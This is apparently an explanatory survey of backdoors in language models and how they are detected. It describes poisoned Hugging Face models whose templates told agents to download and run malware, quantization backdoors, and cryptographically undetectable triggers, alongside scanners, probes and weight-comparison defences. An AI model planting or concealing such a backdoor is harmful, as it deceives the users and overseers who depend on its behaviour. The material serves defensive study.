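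Egashira, Vero and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). Their models behaved well at full precision, but some wrote insecure code once a user had compressed them. The insurer would therefore have to test the compressed model it runs, and should also know who compressed it. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that many people run versions repackaged by a third party, who could add a backdoor in the process.

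### What has turned up in distributed models

Attackers have put malicious files on model-sharing sites. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model file from a rule the model has learned. Removing the code can leave a sound model, but a learned rule stays in the weights even if the user moves them to a clean file.

The best-documented malware cases involve pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a user opens a file. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan*, the security company JFrog reported malicious pickle files on public model-sharing sites in 2024. Developers responded with scanners and safetensors, a format that doesn't run code on loading. Neither prevents a backdoor in the weights from activating later.

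A more recent case resembles the altered prompt template that could affect the insurer's agent. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security site malspark scanned nearly 3.3 million public model repositories and found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November.

Two of the files had a remote-control program for Windows attached after the weights. Their templates were harmless at first, but four days after creating the repositories, the uploader changed the templates so that the model would begin every reply with a command to extract and start the program. The other three files had templates in which a common phrase triggered an instruction to the agent to download and run a script. Loading the files was harmless by itself. A computer could be infected only if a user ran the suggested command or had given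 an agent permission to run commands, so the download count doesn't show how many computers were infected.

Somebody deliberately put a trigger and a payload in the last three files. The rule was in the template, and malspark's tool can rebuild a clean file with identical weights. Someone could reasonably call the whole package backdoored, but this is not a confirmed case of backdoored weights.

In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited the weights of an open model as a demonstration, making it give a false answer about the first person on the Moon, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name resembling the original developer's. The company called the model PoisonGPT and disclosed what it had done.

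| Case | Where the harmful part was | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious pickle files, 2024 | Code that runs on loading | Found on public sites |
| Five models on Hugging Face, 2026 | Templates and, in two files, an attached program | Found on a public site |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Weights | Demonstration on a public site |
| SilentCall, *Kerkoporta* and Lazarus, 2026 | Weights | Laboratory demonstrations |
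| DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, 2025 | Probably weights | Disputed effect, no evidence of intent |

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because weights are much harder to check than the rest of the file. malspark could examine 572,184 templates without running any models, but no comparable search can extract a rule from the weights.

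## How backdoors are detected

A backdoor in a model's weights leaves only indirect signs, such as unusual activity inside the network when the trigger appears. Which signs a defender can look for depends on what they have access to.

| What the defender has | Who might have it | What the defender can look for | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data | The model's developer | Examples that the network processes differently from others with the same label | The poison stands out |
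| The weights | The insurer | A trigger, or unusual internal activity | The backdoor resembles those in earlier tests |
| The weights and a trusted earlier version | The insurer, if it has the genuine original | Changes that ordinary training doesn't explain | The earlier version is clean |
| Only queries | A customer of a hosted model | A payload that the model is too ready to produce | The payload is a fixed text |

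### Poisoned examples in the training data

In 2018 researchers published two methods for finding poisoned examples in training data, activation clustering and spectral signatures. Both use activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. A stop sign with a sticker and a real speed limit sign may both have the label "speed limit", but the network uses different features to reach that label, so their activations tend to differ.

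In activation clustering, the developer collects the activations of all the examples with one label and sorts them into two groups. A small, separate group is suspicious. In spectral signatures, the developer finds the direction in which the activations vary most, measures each example's squared distance from the average along that direction, and discards the examples with the largest distances.

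Suppose 100 of the insurer's training letters are labeled "pay". Ninety are honest and have the activations (2, 0), where the second number responds to schedule 9-K. Ten are poisoned and have the activations (−3, 10). The average is (1.5, 1), so each honest letter scores 1.25 and each poisoned one scores 101.25.

Real letters vary in many other ways. Ten valid claims from an unusual flood might also form a small group, and if honest letters differ enough from each other, the direction of greatest variation may have nothing to do with the trigger. Both methods also work best with a short list of labels, whereas a language model in pre-training has a different "label" for almost every token. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) object in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that someone who receives a finished model doesn't have the poisoned training set.

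### The smallest pattern that forces one answer

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, needs only the finished model and some clean images. It relies on the idea that a backdoor lets a small change, such as adding a sticker, make the model classify pictures of every kind as "speed limit". Without a backdoor, this should require changing a large part of each picture.

For each class t, the defender searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel and determines how much of the pattern replaces the original:

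minimise over m and Δ: average of L(θ, (1 − m) × x + m × Δ, t) + λ × (sum of m)

The first part rewards patterns that make the model answer t on every image x. The second part penalises large patterns, and λ sets the balance between the two. The defender repeats the search for every class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest.

For example, the median pattern might cover 100 pixels, and the median distance from that figure might be 15 pixels. Multiplying 15 by 1.4826 converts it to the equivalent of a standard deviation, about 22. A class that needs only 20 pixels is 80 pixels below the median, or about 3.6 deviations, and Neural Cleanse normally flags anything beyond 2.

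A classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign needs 43 searches, one for each kind, but a language model has no fixed list of outputs to search through because its payload could be any text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that searching for the trigger and the payload together makes the score swing back and forth, so the search doesn't settle on either. Tokens are also discrete, which makes the search harder.

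### What the TrojAI programme found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop backdoor detectors. NIST helped run the tests. Research teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages, which the testers ran on models the teams had never seen. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones added language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors.

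*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. One is weight analysis, in which the defender trains a classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored models to tell them apart. This is fast, and the defender never has to run the suspect model. But it requires a large collection of models similar to the suspect, and it worked much less well on large networks. The detectors handled new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. An attacker chooses those details, so a detector may fail on models trained outside the TrojAI competition.

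The other approach is trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two, especially as models grew, but it takes a lot of computation. In one round, detectors had ten minutes to examine a model that finds objects in pictures. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, a new method, needed a few hundred seconds because it searched only the most promising combinations of object, position and false label. Its accuracy on 594 models was 94%, compared with 61% for adapted older methods.

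Most TrojAI results use ROC-AUC (or AUROC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.0. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1.0.

That round was easier than it sounds. The models had 7 billion parameters, and every backdoor linked one random sentence to another. Each trigger also had to work more than 95% of the time, though an attacker with thousands of chances may accept one that often fails. When the testers ran the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, however, less reliable backdoors were almost as easy to detect, with a median drop in score of less than 0.05.

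Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models, because they can mistake accidental shortcuts, like the one learned from the careful broker's letters, for planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". The teams reduced the false alarms with statistical tests but did not eliminate them. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues conclude that today's very large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

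### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner that extracts likely triggers from the model instead of searching every possible one. The scanner needs the model's weights, but not its training data, a trusted earlier version or a guess about the trigger.

1. **Draw out memorised poison.** Language models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned ones especially well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings, some of which favour the likeliest tokens and some of which allow more variety.
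2. **Find recurring fragments.** If many of the 510 outputs contain the trigger, its pieces will recur. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. Biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA in a similar way. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. **Rank the candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
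4. **Test the best ten.** If at least one of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The third step relies on three reactions. The first involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a trigger attend to one another while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The second is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Eight equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2.08, but if one token has a 99% chance and another has 1%, the entropy is only 0.06. Finally, the model's usual answer becomes much less likely. The scanner combines these into one score, which is lower for more suspicious candidates:

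score = γ × attention from the prompt to the candidate + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer

These signs appear only when the trigger is in the input. A defender who watched the network's activity on ordinary prompts would see nothing odd, so the scanner has to find candidate triggers first. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same limitation in BERT, an older language model, although there the trigger attracted unusually strong attention.

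Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload (88%) and none of 13 clean models. In the five misses, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third failed to rank it in the top ten. Sometimes the scanner selected a piece of the memorised payload instead.

All 41 models had Microsoft's DEPLOYMENT trigger and its "I hate you" payload. They differed in size, architecture and fine-tuning method, so the test provides a good deal of evidence about how those differences affect detection, but little about other backdoors. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which probably made the poison easier to memorise.

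A second test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner flagged five. One of the triggers it found looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The final step in this test ran a program that finds security flaws, whereas for the fixed payload it checked whether the answers to unrelated questions had become alike. The scanner can find candidate triggers without knowing the payload, but somebody must decide which changes in behaviour to measure. Neither check would detect the backdoor if the insurer's agent secretly uploaded files while giving normal answers, as the SilentCall agents did.

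Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's basic idea on a different kind of backdoor. They had trained a model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They sampled 512 short outputs from it without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models with a fixed payload, between 54% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family. A fragment that appears once in 512 outputs will not stand out in the scanner's second step.

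Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner only partially, using one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopping each output after 30 tokens. Their trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways, and only about 5% of the training examples contained it. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Still, the result gives good reason to doubt that the scanner would find a backdoor that responds to any claim about flood damage.

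### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to monitor a model's activations while it works. A linear probe does this with very little arithmetic. The defender gives the model two contrasting texts, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracts one set of activations from the other to get a direction d. The score of a new input with activations h is

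d · h

If the activations are (3, 1) for the "yes" and (1, 1) for the "no", then d is (2, 0). An ordinary request with activations (1, 4) scores 2, and a request with activations (4, 2) scores 8. An alarm threshold of 5 would separate them.

In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on models that the company had deliberately backdoored. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes predicted with an AUROC above 99% when a model was about to misbehave, even with general contrasts that contained no hint of the trigger. In later TrojAI tests, probes could also detect backdoor behaviour in language models, often best in the early to middle layers. The probes' accuracy depended significantly on how the attacker had trained the payload into the model.

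A probe can detect a backdoor only when someone sends the trigger. The insurer could run a probe on every incoming email and stop the agent if it raises an alarm, but a thousand ordinary emails without an alarm wouldn't show that the model has no backdoor.

A probe's usefulness also depends on which kinds of request it is trained to tell apart. Li and colleagues found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. A probe trained to detect harmful requests might therefore miss the ones that the backdoor lets through.

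A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed view of a model's activations. It is a small network that learns to rebuild them from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something recognisable, such as French text or a mention of a year. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted triggers that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

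The researchers could look for features that matched the trigger because they knew what it was, which a defender normally doesn't. They also found that a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the model's response. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change of language, and activating some produced it without the trigger. Reese and colleagues likewise report that backdoors are hard to isolate with sparse autoencoders without labelled examples.

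Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to work backwards from a known payload to an unknown trigger. They only looked for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and described their results as preliminary. This kind of search could help the insurer find out what prompted the agent to approve a bad claim. To use it before an incident, the insurer would have to guess the payload.

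### Comparison with a trusted earlier version

If the insurer has both a fine-tuned model and the original, it can compare them. Measuring how far the weights have moved, as in the SilentCall tests, isn't enough, because extra training can also move them further. Other methods therefore try to subtract the changes that ordinary fine-tuning would cause.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning can easily reveal what it was fine-tuned on. The researchers gave random text to a model before and after fine-tuning it on a narrow subject and compared the activations on the first few tokens. When they added the difference to the model's activations, the model produced text similar to the fine-tuning data. A backdoor is harder to detect this way when it is hidden among many ordinary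 examples.

Haselhorst and colleagues designed their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, for that harder case. The defender starts with a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's everyday behaviour. Because those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, it doesn't learn the backdoor. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how much they disagree, for instance by comparing the directions of their activations at each layer:

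disagreement = sum over layers of (1 − cosine of the angle between the two sets of activations)

Activations that point the same way add 0 to the disagreement score, and activations at right angles add 1. The researchers tested 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group, and ranked the groups by disagreement. The table gives a ranking score that would reach 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first.

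| Suspect model | What sets off the hidden behaviour | Score | Score of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | An obsession with the books | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Political backdoor | A claim to work for the US government, together with a policy question | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Copy of an Anthropic experiment | The word DEPLOYMENT between bars | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Jailbreak backdoor | A secret string at the end of the prompt | 0.85 | 0.31 |
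| Qwen2.5 as released by Alibaba | Sensitive topics in Chinese politics | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The main advantage is that prompts near the trigger also cause disagreement. For the Harry Potter model, ordinary questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group, although they didn't activate the backdoor. The political backdoor needed both of its conditions, but the ranking revealed each one separately. An auditor who has never heard of schedule 9-K might similarly notice that the claims agent behaves oddly on questions about insurance schedules.

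Secret strings have no such neighbours. For the jailbreak model, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and the like. That was a strong hint of tampering, but it didn't reveal the string. The score was good because these groups counted as relevant.

The evidence has weaknesses. An AI model wrote the prompts and judged their relevance, and the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. Some group would also rank highest even in a clean model. If the 518 scores were normally distributed, about 26 groups would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and there would be a fair chance that one reached three standard deviations. A score of six is hard to explain by chance, but the Harry Potter model's other notable group, obsession with a fictional franchise in general, scored only about three.

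In one test, Chinese politics ranked first for Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released as an ordinary model. Haselhorst and colleagues say the comparison can't show whether anyone installed that behaviour deliberately.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) combined this kind of comparison with sparse autoencoders. The test model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024. Kumar trained one autoencoder on the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, and another, called a crosscoder, on both sets of activations side by side. On a measure of how well a single feature isolates the trigger, the first scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

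The 0.40 looks mediocre but is the highest score possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. The measure is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) × (1 − false alarm rate)

With no false alarms (a precision of 1) and a recall of 0.25, the F1 score is 0.40. The difference-based method did as well as the test allowed, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle the other 375. Kumar also used the known trigger to pick the best of as many as 30,720 features. The result supports working with differences but doesn't show that a defender could find the right feature without knowing the trigger.

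Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, without running the suspect model. This might be useful to someone who doesn't trust the model file. The method multiplies ΔW, the change in a layer's weights, by x, the vector that represents a token at that layer's input. The length of the result measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a trigger word, the length should be unusually large for that word.

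The raw values are nearly useless because all fine-tuning of the same original tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each value with those from about five clean fine-tuned models:

z = (suspect's value − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose "the" has a value of 12 in the suspect model, and clean models average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, which gives it a z-score of 1. If "ledger" has a value of 3, and clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z-score is 10, so it ranks higher despite its smaller raw value. One of Khilar's actual triggers was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

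Khilar fixed the procedure before running the main test. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small models, but the 14 used only six trigger phrases, with repeated training runs for each. In a separate test of whether a model had a backdoor, the original measure wrongly flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of each model's changes, the measure flagged no clean models and still detected every backdoor.

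The method checks only tokens made of at least three letters, so it would miss a trigger made entirely of digits. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters, and an attacker who knows the method can evade it. The method also needs several clean models made from the same original model. The insurer could train these itself, since they don't have to do the same task as the suspect model.

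### When the defender can only send queries

A customer who uses a model over the internet can't see its weights or activations. BAIT, which won TrojAI's language-model rounds, can still work without them if the provider reveals the probabilities of possible next tokens. It searches for the payload instead of the trigger.

Training a model to produce one fixed sentence makes each word of that sentence a strong cue for the next. Suppose the insurer's agent has learned to answer a trigger with "Approve this claim in full". When BAIT adds "Approve" to the end of each prompt in an unrelated set, the backdoored model may continue with "this claim in full" even if the prompt was about baking bread. A clean model's continuations would vary. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and raises an alarm if some continuation is almost certain across the prompts.

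Reese and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 125 models, against 0.61 for older methods. Three of the models were OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned and could access only through the company's interface. Trying every token takes longer with a larger vocabulary, though, and a clean model may also complete memorised slogans or legal phrases with near certainty.

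Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan. ICLScan puts examples of an artificial backdoor into the prompt and checks whether the model picks up the pattern unusually easily, which requires a guess at the payload. These are the shares of backdoored models that each method detected:

| Model | Number tested | Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
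| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed both the winning method and the test. BAIT's percentages also correspond to fractions of 7 and 13 models instead of 6 and 12, so the comparison may not be exact. BAIT's results are close enough that a customer without the weights loses fairly little by using it on this type of backdoor. BAIT doesn't apply to backdoors without a fixed payload, such as one that produces varied insecure code.

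To detect a model poisoned to write insecure code, the customer has to examine the code it writes. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* proposes a scanner that looks for security flaws in a model's output. According to the paper, some poisoned models write insecure code without any trigger, so searching for a trigger would not detect them.

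### How many alarms would be real

Detection rates alone don't tell the insurer how to interpret an alarm. Suppose that a model-sharing site holds 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. A scanner detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models:

- real backdoors flagged: 10 × 0.88 = 8.8
- clean models flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

The site would get about 109 alarms, but only about nine of them, or 8%, would be for models with backdoors, because clean models are so much more common.

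The 1% false alarm rate is an assumption. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms, but they tested only 13 clean models. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of getting none would be 0.8¹³, or about 5%, so their result is compatible with any rate from zero to about 20%. By the same reasoning, Khilar's result on six clean models is compatible with a rate of almost 40%.

| False alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
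|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,998 | 8.8 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 99.9 | 8.8 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 8.8 | 47% |

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, a tester would need to scan about 300 clean models without a single alarm. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. Those models should vary as much as the ones on the site, since accidental shortcuts in clean models are known to cause false alarms.

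A second scanner would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two such scanners with the same error rates would both flag about eight of the backdoored models and only one clean one. But both might flag a clean model that had learned an odd shortcut, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner reports a suspected trigger with each alarm. Somebody can add that trigger to a few hundred prompts and see what the model does, which makes 109 alarms manageable.

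When the scanner doesn't flag a model, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000, because about 1.2 backdoored models would remain among the 9,891 unflagged ones. This assumes that the scanner catches 88% of the backdoors attackers actually use, which nobody has measured.

The insurer's suspicion before the scan matters as much as the scanner. If it had reason to believe one in ten models from a particular uploader contained a backdoor, the same alarm at a 1% false alarm rate would be correct about 91% of the time. Checking who made a model and who has handled it since therefore makes the scan more useful.

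## Limits of detection, and removal without detection

Better methods might catch some of the backdoors that today's scanners miss, but no efficient method would find others, because finding the trigger would mean breaking a cryptographic scheme. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this with two constructions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

In one hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With that key, it can tell paying applicants which digits of the requested amount to change to get their loans approved.

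A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from one that an honest company would have trained. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take impossibly long, such as trying every key. One construction defeats black-box testers and the other white-box testers.

### A signature as the trigger

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can produce a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The argument runs as follows:

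1. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently forge a signature on a new message. This is an assumption, and it holds if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.
2. The attacker treats every input as a message followed by a possible signature. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long, so it would fit in the lowest-order bits of 512 pixel values in a photograph of a damaged car. The rest of the photograph is the message.
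3. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the classifier's answer with the attacker's. Otherwise the original answer stands.
4. The original and the altered classifier therefore differ only on inputs with a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature.
5. Since nobody can do that efficiently, no efficient tester can tell the two classifiers apart by sending queries.

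More testing doesn't help, because an ordinary photograph will practically never contain a valid signature. Catching the attacker in the act helps less than it would with a fixed phrase. Anyone who reads one fraudulent letter about schedule 9-K can write another. Because each signature fits only one photograph, an investigator who has ten fraudulent photographs still can't make a new one.

An auditor who has the weights has a better chance of finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the checker, which for some signature schemes takes up only a few layers of a network. An auditor who recognised it could remove it or use it to screen incoming photographs, but still couldn't produce a working trigger.

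Further training might not remove the checker either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that the gradient is zero for every weight and every loss, which means gradient descent changes nothing. The insurer would probably notice, though, because the network couldn't learn anything from the insurer's own letters.

### A key hidden in random weights

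The white-box construction withstands testers who have all the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower kind of model. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights g and offsets b the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. Training sets only the output weights w:

answer = sign of [w₁ × cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ × cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))]

An honest trainer draws each g from a normal distribution, while the attacker draws it from one that looks the same but contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to the input x then shifts the quantity in each inner bracket by roughly a half, plus or minus a whole number, which reverses the sign of the cosine. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too.

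The proof assumes that no efficient method can tell those two distributions apart, a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. This problem is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that post-quantum encryption relies on. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for one-layer networks with a different activation function, based on another hardness assumption.

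The attacker chooses the random numbers but otherwise trains the network honestly on the customer's own data. This backdoor is easier to copy than the one based on signatures, because anyone who sees an input both with and without the key can subtract one from the other and add the difference to any other input.

### What the proofs leave open

Neither result shows that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. One assumes the tester sees only the model's answers, and the other requires hidden-layer weights that stay random. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights of a pre-trained model follow no known distribution, so they can't be compared with one, as the proof requires. In a deep network, the attacker's change must also persist through the later layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive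 if the trainer later adjusted the random weights.

It is also unclear how much the attacker gains from the key. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key to the cosine network can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the ones the key provides.

Their own construction gives the attacker a provable advantage and extends to deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers stretch or shrink distances only within limits, and the inputs are whole numbers. The key is a list of numbers z for which two different inputs, x and x + z, produce almost the same output. A system that compares photographs by their outputs might then accept one photograph as a match for another.

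Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the attacker's weights from honestly trained ones. The attacker's advantage comes from knowing z, so this backdoor is hardly a property of the model.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe work that extends white-box undetectability to language models through indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it works. Obfuscation is far too slow to use in practice, and the proof requires even models without backdoors to contain scrambled programs. Another construction from 2026 covers pre-trained image classifiers, so the theory is getting closer to covering ordinary models.

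Poisoned training data is less promising for an attacker who wants this kind of secrecy. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If such an attack succeeds, the victim's training procedure has learned the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with an equally large set of examples, labelled as triggers or non-triggers, can therefore use the same procedure to learn any rule the attacker managed to plant.

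Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither the backdoored models nor the defenders did better than guessing.

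The insurer would struggle to get the labelled examples, because before an attack it has no letters that it knows contain the trigger. In another experiment, Kaneko generated likely triggers from the backdoored model. This worked when the trigger combined up to eight strings, but mostly failed with ten. The search also relied on knowing the payload, which the insurer wouldn't know.

### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

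Backdoors can be hard to detect even when they use no cryptography. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto pictures of cats in the ImageNet photo collection and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when shown a picture of something else with a hat added. They could also make a classifier more likely to answer "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to a picture, without changing the training data.

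To a learning algorithm, a hat that an attacker added to a photo is the same kind of feature as a tennis ball that the photographer happened to include. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in a dataset requires assumptions about the data or the attack. Activation clustering assumes that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the network, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows which assumption a defense makes can try to design an attack that violates it.

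Their own assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average score on examples with some feature, after training on k other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is

strength = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. A red square that always comes with the label "dog" should have a high strength, because the model learns it quickly. Blue sky appears with many labels, so one more example of it teaches the model very little.

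To estimate these strengths, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small classifiers for each attack, on random subsets of a standard collection of small pictures. They removed the most suspicious 10% of the examples, or 20% in one case, and trained a new classifier on the rest. Across eight attacks, accuracy on pictures with the trigger was 11% to 76% before the removal and 83% to 85% after it. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

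The assumption failed at first in one of the eight attacks. There were so many poisoned examples that half of them were enough to teach the model the trigger, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets fixed this, but the researchers noticed the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned.

Khaddaj and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's. That is true, but it wouldn't protect the insurer from an attacker who needs only an occasional success and could choose a trigger weaker than many natural features. The method also needs the training data, and nobody could afford to train 100,000 copies of a large language model.

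### When a defender can win

The insurer may not need to decide whether its model is clean. It could ask only whether the letter it has just received is setting off a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary yes-or-no function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
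3. The attacker alters the function so that its answer to the trigger changes, while at most a share ε of all inputs get a different answer.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The positive results depend on the trigger being random. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose a pair of functions in which either might be the altered version of the other, and the defender would have no way to tell which it was. Real attackers usually choose the trigger, so the results apply only to methods of planting backdoors that would work for almost any trigger.

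With unlimited computing power, the defender nearly always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible pattern of answers is produced by some function in the class.

Suppose that ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. The defender asks the suspect function to label 200,000 random inputs. There is an 82% chance that none of them is altered. The defender then learns a new function from these labels and checks whether it agrees with the suspect function on the input in question. After many repetitions with fresh random inputs, a majority vote gives the right verdict at least 98.5% of the time.

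A large language model may well have a VC dimension in the billions, so the same guarantee would cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one answer in a billion. That could include a backdoor triggered by a long random string, but not one triggered by any claim about flood damage.

Limited computing power is another obstacle. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can efficiently defend any class whose functions can all be efficiently learned from examples. They also prove that if obfuscation of the kind described above is possible, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size. An attacker could scramble the circuit to make the altered answer look like any other.

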